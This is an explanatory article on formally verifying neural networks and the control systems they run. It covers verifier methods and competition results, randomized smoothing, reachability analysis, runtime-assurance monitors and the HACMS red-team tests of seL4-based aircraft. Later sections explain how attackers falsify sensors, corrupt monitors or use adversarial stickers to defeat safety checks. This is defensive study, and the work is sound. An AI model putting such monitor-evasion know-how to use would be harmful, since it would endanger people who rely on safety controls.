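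Linear bounds are harder to find when the input to a ReLU can be either positive or negative. Suppose x₂ may now be as high as 0.5, so that z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.5. The graph of ReLU(z) then bends at z = 0, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The upper line, (5z + 0.5)/6, joins the ends of the graph. The lower line can be either z or 0, since ReLU(z) is never below either. Choosing z shows that the output is at least 2x₁, and so at least 0.8, which proves the requirement, but choosing 0 shows only that it is at least x₁ + x₂, and so at least 0.5, which is too low to prove it. Some verifiers therefore use an optimiser to pick the lower line for each ReLU.

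Both methods are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved. But they are incomplete, because they can fail to prove a property that is true.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases. With the wider range for x₂, suppose the output must never exceed 1.25. The upper line gives a limit of about 1.27, which isn't good enough. So the verifier considers the two possible signs of x₁ − x₂ separately:

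| Case | Output | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₁ | 1.2 |
| x₁ < x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 |

Both limits are below 1.25, which proves the requirement. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier splits cases, either by the sign of a ReLU's input or by cutting the range of a network input in two, until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. For ReLU networks it always finishes eventually, but 30 ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign can produce over a billion cases.

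No known method avoids this growth on every network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos cite proofs that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it only takes one run of the network, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds, where a typical condition is "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

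1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network can add up these expressions for the whole list, and further ReLUs can check that every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The competition uses 100 networks of this kind to test verifiers, because the organisers know the right answers in advance.

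### Results of the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, gives every tool the same problems and a choice of computers that cost the same to rent. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks (sets of related problems) and 9 extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones.

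The table covers the regular benchmarks. For 2025, the organisers counted wrong answers under two rules. The strict rule accepted a counterexample only if it exactly violated the property on the organisers' own computer. The tolerant rule also accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth.

| Tool | Solved, 2025 (strict) | Wrong, 2025 (strict / tolerant) | Solved, 2026 | Wrong, 2026 |
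|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 / 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 / 2 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 / 17 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 / 19 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 / 20 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 / 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 / 437 | 559 | 2 |

The problems changed between the two years, so the totals don't measure progress. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years and solved 94% of the regular problems in 2026. Vibecheck came second with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

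Progress in verification is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found a counterexample in the other 47.

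Results on other physical systems varied. One benchmark tests whether networks that predict how to run a power grid can make predictions that break the grid's operating limits by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of these 69 properties and found counterexamples to 6. For networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 36.

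The 2025 networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but a network's size does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, but only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Some of the large network's properties allowed only a few pixels to change, while the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the problems that a simple verifier could solve. Transformers also contain more complicated functions than ReLU, which are harder to enclose between straight lines.

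### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, can be used without knowing the network's inner workings. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them, and returns the most common class. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than

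R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the most probable class. The size of a change here is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99, then p_B is at most 0.01, and the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326. The radius R is therefore 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

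The proof assumes the worst network consistent with these probabilities. Altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and in the worst case the cloud moves straight towards a flat boundary with the wrong class on the far side. If 99% of the copies are on the near side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, a distance of 1.16. The attacker has to move the centre that far for half of the copies to cross.

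Random sampling can support a guarantee against attackers here because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has altered the image. The guarantee would fail if the attacker could predict or control the random numbers.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On a graphics card of the time, certifying an image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

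The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower bound on p_A at this confidence is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), one method with σ = 0.25 certifies 96% of handwritten-digit images at a radius of 0.75 but none at a radius of 1, which is just beyond the cap of about 0.95.

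For everyday predictions, 100 noisy copies take only 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of ImageNet images at that setting. With 10,000 copies, this fell to 1%. An attacker can make the program fail to answer far more often. A change just inside the certified radius can reduce the top class to barely over half of the copies, and the program then can't determine which class is most probable. The certificate is still valid because the most probable class hasn't changed, but the utility gets no water level and needs a safe fallback.

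*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. A variant in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and certifies images nearly ten times as fast.

### Networks with a built-in limit

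Another approach is to design the network so that a small change in its input can't change its output much. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of K, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d. Suppose the tank's network answers "below 4 metres" whenever its output f(x) is positive. An input change smaller than |f(x)|/K then can't reverse the answer. With an output of 0.8 and K = 1, the input would have to move by at least 0.8.

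According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), such a certificate takes no more computation than one ordinary run of the network. The utility could therefore calculate one for every camera frame. The calculation doesn't use sampling, so there is no risk of error from an unlucky sample.

A small enough K is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but if each of ten layers can double a change, K is 1,024 and the certified radius is too small to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build every layer so that it can't enlarge a change, mostly by using matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Their largest networks have between one and two billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest in the competition.

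### Certified accuracy on standard image sets

The first three rows of this table are for the 2026 competition's networks, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. The last three are for Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks from 2019. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
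| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 per pixel value | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 norm of 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 norm of 1 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 norm of 3 | 44% | 12% |

The ImageNet figures are no longer the best. Hu and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for changes measured by the ℓ2 norm.

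Certificates that limit changes to the input in different ways are hard to compare. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each value by 1/255 gives a total change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, so an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 1.16 doesn't cover even that change.

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved worsens its performance on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network for 8/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs. Its training, like that of the other networks in the first three rows, partly rewards tight interval bounds, which limits how well the network can fit the data. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned several such training methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger changes. Reading a gauge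 is probably closer to recognising handwritten digits than to classifying photographs, so the utility might get a much better trade-off.

An attacker can also choose which image to alter, so if 66% of images have a certificate, the attacker can wait for one of the other 34%. And a certificate calculated for a live camera frame guarantees only that a small change won't alter the network's answer, whether or not the network has read the gauge correctly.

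### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts 100,000,000 before adding 1. Different processors add up a network's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

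Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output satisfies the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts as evidence that another tool's proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule can settle such borderline cases for every computer.

For the tank, the utility could ask for a proof with a margin. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.0001, a proof that the exact output is at least 0.7001 guarantees at least 0.7 on the real device. The verifier also has to examine the network that the device runs, because engineers often round a network's parameters to fit it onto a small processor, which produces a different network.

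Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. The 2026 counts of wrong answers combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, although a false proof is much more dangerous because it makes an unsafe network appear safe. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox is unsound even when it works as intended, because it can report that a property is true after a search that finds no violation.

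The competition can also miss false proofs, because on most problems the organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. ACT may be right about all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the designers had already removed most of the transformer problems that had adversarial examples. One remedy, which the organisers call a longer-term goal, is for each verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it.

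### Stickers, lighting and other physical changes

An attacker without access to the utility's computers can still put a sticker on the gauge or shine a lamp at it. Suppose the camera's images have 224 by 224 pixels and the sticker covers 20 by 20 of them, changing each value by half of the full range. The ℓ2 norm of this change is about 17. If a lamp brightens every pixel value by a tenth of the range, the norm is about 39. Both norms far exceed 3, the largest radius in the table above, and both changes far exceed 8/255 per pixel value. The network may well read the gauge correctly in both cases, but none of these certificates guarantees it. The certificates also don't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular sticker could trigger.

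Researchers can sometimes choose a region that fits the physical change better. A simple model of brightness has one variable, the amount added to every pixel value, and a verifier can examine that variable's whole range even though the pixels change a lot. The competition includes a few problems of this type. In one benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several tools proved 64 of the 72 properties and found counterexamples to the other 8. The proofs apply to the images that the second network generates, which may differ from real slanted handwriting.

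In another benchmark, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. The best tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but only for shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. Vibration from a passing lorry would probably move the utility's camera further.

Small limits on pixel changes make more sense for an attacker who has to avoid notice. Someone who controls the connection between the camera and the network can send yesterday's picture of a half-empty tank instead of changing pixels by 2/255. The certificate matters if an operator or another program also checks the images and would notice a large change. Even then, it covers one image at a time, whereas a network that controls the pump also affects the images it receives later.

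## Does a guarantee for a neural network hold for the whole control system?

A guarantee for a neural network alone doesn't hold for the whole control system, because the controller's output affects the inputs it receives later. Engineers need either a proof that covers the network and the plant together over many steps, or a second device that takes over when the network makes a dangerous mistake.

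### Harmless mistakes and harmful small errors

Suppose the network that reads the gauge now controls when the pump stops. If it once outputs "4 metres or more" at a level of 3.5 metres, the pump stops early and the tank holds a little less water. If it once outputs "below 4 metres" at 4 metres, the pump runs for another six minutes and adds at most 5 centimetres. Either mistake alone is harmless, but ten of the second kind in a row can raise the level to 4.5 metres, and 20 can fill the tank. Random mistakes would rarely produce such a run, but an attacker whose sticker makes the network misread the gauge at every check can cause ten in a row in an hour.

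Errors too small for any certificate to rule out can also grow. Suppose a permitted sensor error pushes a drone 1 centimetre off course at every step. A control loop that shrinks deviations keeps the total small, but one that enlarges them by 10% per step can leave the drone 11.6 metres off course after 50 steps. The network's certificate could be the same in both cases. Bulusu describes a real attack of this kind, in which a sound at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope readings slightly wrong and the feedback loop turns the error into a loss of control.

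### Following every possible course of the plant

Closed-loop reachability analysis calculates an enclosure, a region that contains every state the plant could be in, one step at a time. Suppose a network adjusts the tank's pump once an hour and always moves the level halfway to a target of 3.5 metres. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Enclose the starting states. The level is between 3.0 and 3.2 metres.
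2. Bound the network's output for all these states, using a neural network verifier. The level will rise by between 0.15 and 0.25 metres.
3. Advance the plant. Adding the two ranges gives a level between 3.15 and 3.45 metres.
4. Repeat from the new range until the end of the chosen period.

If no range reaches 4.5 metres, the tank can't overflow during that period.

The result is sound but too wide. The true range after one hour is 3.25 to 3.35 metres, since every level moves halfway to the target. Step 3 combined the lowest level with the smallest rise, although the network produces the smallest rise only at the highest level. The enclosure therefore becomes 50% wider every hour, while the true range halves. After six hours the enclosure includes 4.5 metres, so the proof fails. After ten hours it is 11.5 metres wide, although the tank is only 5 metres deep and the true range is 0.2 millimetres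 wide.

With two or more variables, the shape of the enclosure causes a further loss. Suppose the plant turns its set of possible states by 45 degrees at every step, roughly as a swinging pendulum exchanges position for speed. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. The next step turns that box, and the new box around it is twice as large again. After ten steps, the enclosure has 1,024 times the area of the true set, which has only rotated. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

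In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured this growth for a simulated rover with a neural controller. They calculated the set of states from which the rover might hit an obstacle, once with a tool that fits a new box at every step and once on a fixed grid of states. The set calculated with boxes was 1.9 times as large as the one calculated on the grid over half a second, and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. The grid avoids the wrapping effect because it doesn't fit boxes, but it is practical only for a few variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and 12 need 10²⁴.

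Verification tools for larger systems reduce the growth in three main ways:

- Zonotopes are shapes made by adding line segments together. A rotated square is a zonotope, so the tool can store it exactly instead of boxing it in.
- Taylor models express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small error range. For the tank, the level after one hour is 1.75 plus half the starting level, which gives the correct range of 3.25 to 3.35 metres.
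- Splitting works as in branch and bound, but on the plant's starting states. Halving the range of each of 12 variables already produces 4,096 boxes.

### Results for twelve simulated systems

ARCH-COMP, whose falsification results appear above, also has a category for proofs about neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks. Not every tool attempted every problem. For each problem, the table shows the range of times from the fastest to the slowest tool that settled it.

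| System | State variables | Result | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Verified | 0.1–3.2 |
| Cart with a rotating weight (3 controllers) | 4 | Verified | 0.04–66 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Verified | 7–11 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Verified | 0.6–4.1 |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | Verified | 3.2–7.2 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle (2 controllers) | 4 | Verified | 2.3–412 |
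| Quadrotor drone | 12 | Verified | 33–3,466 |
| Double pendulum (2 controllers) | 4 | One verified, one falsified | 0.4–825 |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | Depends on descent rate and pilot | Up to 0.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | Falsified | 1.9–6.8 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unsolved | – |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Unsolved | – |

The table omits immrax's results for the single pendulum and the rotating body, which are for a different version of the problem. CORA did verify the pole on a cart after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original width. Spacecraft docking is hard because its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The set of problems solved has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes instead of 40 on one of the double pendulums.

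The quadrotor is the largest system for which any tool proved the requirement. It has 12 state variables and a controller with three layers of 64 neurons. It must reach a given height and stay there within a five-second period. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. None of the networks in the 12 benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons, far fewer than in the largest networks that tools can verify without the rest of the control system.

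Training can make a controller much easier to verify. For the robot, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained on individual states and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states to make it robust to small differences.

### What the cruise control and aircraft proofs cover

In the cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. The car is travelling at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car, when the car in front brakes. All four tools proved that the gap stays above a safe distance, 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, for the next five seconds. The car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second by then, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of the braking. The proof also assumes that the network receives the true distance and speeds, so it doesn't cover an attack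 that adds 30 metres to the measured distance.

The aircraft benchmark uses nine networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the pilot is descending towards it. The requirement is that the two stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice, but the tools simplified this to always choosing the middle one or always the one that brings the aircraft closest:

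| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| 25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

At 22.5 feet per second, the answer depends on whether the pilot is average or hostile. Even the "worst" pilot may not be the worst possible, because a milder acceleration at first could lead the networks to give worse advice later. But a violation isn't yet a near collision, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally when the ten seconds end.

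This pilot is the closest thing to an attacker in the 12 benchmarks. The unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001 in acceleration, which could represent a very weak attacker. None of the benchmarks includes falsified sensor readings.

The proofs also depend on timing. Three tools verified the single pendulum with a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a controller that responds continuously, and it found that the same network then violates the requirement. (immrax's result for the rotating body is "falsified" in the table but "verified" in the text.) An attacker who can delay or speed up messages might therefore invalidate a proof without changing what the messages contain.

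### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for unlimited time without following the plant step by step. The engineer looks for a function h that is zero or positive only in safe states, and shows that from every such state the controller guarantees

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, the right-hand side is never negative, so h never becomes negative and the plant stays safe.

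For the tank, let h be 4.5 metres minus the level, and let γ be 0.2. The level may then rise between checks by at most a fifth of the remaining distance to 4.5 metres, which is 10 centimetres at a level of 4 metres and 2 centimetres at 4.4 metres. The pump adds at most 5 centimetres between checks, so a controller satisfies the inequality if it never runs the pump above 4.25 metres. An engineer could use a neural network verifier to check this condition for every level.

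If the sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the controller has to stop the pump at a reading of 4.15 metres. If an attacker can falsify the reading by a metre, the controller has to stop the pump at 3.25 metres, and the town loses much of its storage. With large enough errors, there may be no suitable function h. Finding one is also hard for complicated plants, because there is no general method for doing so.

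### Handing control to a simpler controller

With runtime assurance, engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. A monitor checks each command before it reaches the plant and replaces dangerous ones. In the oldest version, the Simplex architecture, the replacement comes from a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in words is:

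- if the desired command would keep the next state in the safe set, use it;
- otherwise, use the backup's command.

The safe set has to be smaller than the set of states that satisfy the requirement, because the monitor has to act while the backup controller can still succeed. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but no backup controller can prevent the crash.

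This approach saved a student F-16 pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same approach works when the primary controller is a neural network instead of a person, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

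A cautious monitor may, however, override good commands. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that a Simplex system can give the network only as much freedom as the backup controller's proven region allows. The alternative is a safety filter, which changes each command only as much as safety requires, for example by enforcing the barrier inequality. Filters have to solve an optimisation problem at every step and can make the commands switch rapidly back and forth. Jäger and colleagues build the safe region during operation from several backup controllers, and when they injected faults, their simpler controllers kept a mobile robot safe.

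Even the backup controller doesn't need a safety proof in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands to groups of F-16s, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

### When the attacker corrupts the monitor

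If the monitor reads the same level sensor as the network, one frozen reading defeats both. The mechanical float on the town's tank is much less vulnerable to this because it responds to the water itself. The monitor should also run on a separate device, because an attacker who can rewrite its program can defeat it without falsifying any readings.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that, if there is no noise and the attacker controls q sensors, a monitor can guarantee safety without needless interruptions only if the remaining readings determine which side of the safety boundary the plant is on, whichever 2q sensors are removed. This resembles the condition for recovering the plant's full state, but it is easier to meet because the monitor needs less information. Sensors that the attacker can't reach help even more. If they determine the plant's side of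 the boundary by themselves, the monitor can still guarantee safety when the attacker controls all the others.

When the condition fails, an attacker can make a safe plant and an unsafe one produce identical readings, and no monitor can tell them apart, however much data or computing power it has. The monitor can still prevent the unsafe outcome by assuming the worst, but the attacker can then trigger the backup at will when the plant is near the boundary. Suppose the tank's three sensors read 3.0, 4.6 and 4.6 metres, and any two of them might be false. A monitor that must prevent an overflow has to stop the pump. If the true level is 3.0, the attacker has used two false readings to cut off the town's supply. The backup is a good defence only if the plant can tolerate it for as long as the attack lasts.

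Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, put this worst-case approach on a real drone. Their filter works out every state consistent with the readings if one measurement might be false, and requires a command that satisfies the barrier inequality for all of them. (*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) uses the same idea.) The drone had to stay inside a square six metres wide while the researchers altered one of its two position readings:

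| Attack on one position reading | Ordinary safety filter | Secure safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.5 m | Left the square | Safe |
| Scaled to a quarter | Left the square | Safe |
| Shifted by 1.5 m | Left the square | Safe, but more cautious |
| Random noise added | Stayed inside | Safe |

In an earlier simulation with a larger square, a shift of 0.5 metres did no harm even with the ordinary filter. So a single successful test against a "shift attack" would have meant little without the size of the shift.

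The drone's guarantee holds for one falsified measurement, limited noise on the others and a linear model of the flight. It also assumes that a suitable command always exists, which is difficult to check beforehand. When there was no suitable command, the drone received a command to stop moving. The test was also easier than a real attack in one way, because the two sets of readings were copies of the same data, while readings from two independent sensors would have differed slightly even before the attack.

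### Proofs for controllers that use a camera

A camera produces far more numbers than a position sensor, and a neural network has to turn them into an estimate of the plant's state. Researchers have tested several methods on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera and a network to steer along a runway.

Lin and colleagues assumed that the network's errors stay within set limits and that an opponent chooses the worst allowed error at every moment. They based the limits on the network's errors on test images. With limits that covered 99.68% of those errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centre line stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that covered 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe, although other settings of the controller passed. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics card.

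The proof assumes that no error exceeds the limits, but the error does exceed them on roughly one test image in 300. An attacker can try to cause an even larger error with an adversarial example. Where its assumptions hold, the method is still much stronger than random testing. In a second study, of a rover steering round obstacles, the calculation found many dangerous states that 10,000 random simulations from each starting state missed.

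The safety filter in *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) accounts for adversarial examples in which an attacker has changed each pixel value by up to 0.021, or about 5/255 if values run from 0 to 1. For each image, it uses linear bounds to calculate all the positions and headings the aircraft might have, and checks the steering command against all of them. In one simulation, an attack drove the aircraft off the runway when the filter was off, but not when it was on. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step on a desktop processor, within the aircraft's 0.1-second control interval.

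The aircraft in this example has only three state variables, and its images have 8 by 16 pixels. The proof also requires a single turn direction that is safe for all the possible states near the edge. If the aircraft might be close to the left edge, a hard right turn is safe wherever it is. But if the attack means that the aircraft could be near either edge, turning away from one steers it towards the other, and the guarantee no longer applies. The filter has to check for this ambiguity during operation.

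Before deployment, engineers face a different problem, because no formula describes what a camera will record. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the camera with a second neural network that generates an image for each state and lighting condition. They apply this to a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. They divide its starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells:

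| Camera model | Verified cells | Falsified cells | Unresolved cells | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier research | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, their own | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the falsified cells reflect the car's braking limit rather than a fault in the network. At full braking the car slows by 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. Almost a third of the starting conditions leave too little room for any controller to stop the car in time. The proof took 1,043 GPU-hours, or six weeks on one processor, which is a lot of computation for a car with two state variables and images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers had so far analysed only three of the unresolved colour cells.

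These results hold for the generated images, and nobody has proved that a real camera produces the same ones. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) has the same limitation. Its generator produces exactly one image for each state, which made the enclosures between 2 and 637 times smaller than with an older generator on four benchmarks. But this means the proof doesn't cover any alteration an attacker could make to the image. Akinwande and colleagues cover a range of lighting, so their proof still holds if an attacker dims the scene within that range. It doesn't cover a sticker on the obstacle, because their generator never produces an image with one.

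## Does formally verified software withstand skilled attackers?

In the best-documented test so far, formally verified software withstood professional attackers well, although they found weaknesses that the proofs didn't cover. This matters for the guarantees described above because a proof about a controller assumes that the computer runs the controller's program as written, and an attacker who exploits a programming error may be able to replace that program.

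### Proving that code meets a specification

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a program should do. To verify the program, engineers prove that it can do only what the specification allows, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

Suppose the tank's PLC stores the level in tenths of a millimetre, as a 16-bit number that can't exceed 32,767. Above about 3.28 metres, the number wraps round to a negative value. The PLC then reads 4 metres as −2.55 metres and never stops the pump. Tests at levels up to 3 metres would all pass. But an attempt to prove that the pump stops at every level from 4 to 5 metres would fail, and that failure would lead the engineer to the error.

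The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system that controls the processor and memory and keeps other programs apart. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of C, another 11 proving the code correct, and nine more improving the proof tools.

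The seL4 proofs show that its C code does only what the specification allows and, on some processors, that the machine code matches the C code. Further proofs show that a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data or obtain its secrets without permission. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) gives the example of a program A that may only send messages to a program B. Even if an attacker controls A, it can change nothing outside itself except B's message buffer and thread state (roughly, whether B is running or waiting).

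seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the gaps. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works as the model predicts. They also assume that no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory.

The security of a system built on a verified kernel also depends on its configuration. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that some configurations of seL4 are unverified, and that verifying the kernel doesn't verify the rest of the system. If an engineer gives a drone's camera software permission to write to the flight controller's memory, the kernel will allow those writes.

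The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the kernel's verified code since the developers completed its correctness proof in 2009, while small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. This is the project's own count, but the comparison is useful because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel.

### The attacks on DARPA's aircraft

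DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The vehicles included two aircraft, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The attackers came from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and the security company Assured Information Security.

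Under the threat model, the attackers had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access. The model excluded radio jamming and hardware faults. It also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even a command to crash.

| Stage | What engineers had changed | Attackers' starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Remote | Took over both aircraft |
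| Phase 1 | Quadcopter: new operating system and most flight software. Helicopter: seL4 underneath the existing Linux system | Remote | Failed to break into the quadcopter in six weeks |
| Phase 2 | Quadcopter: second computer running seL4. Helicopter: part of the mission software rewritten | Remote, then full control of the Linux partition | Failed to break in, or out of the partition, in six weeks |
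| Phase 3 | Quadcopter: all the software. Helicopter: most of it | Included malicious parts on board | Flight attacks failed, but weaknesses remained |

At the start, the attackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, and crash the operator's computer. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

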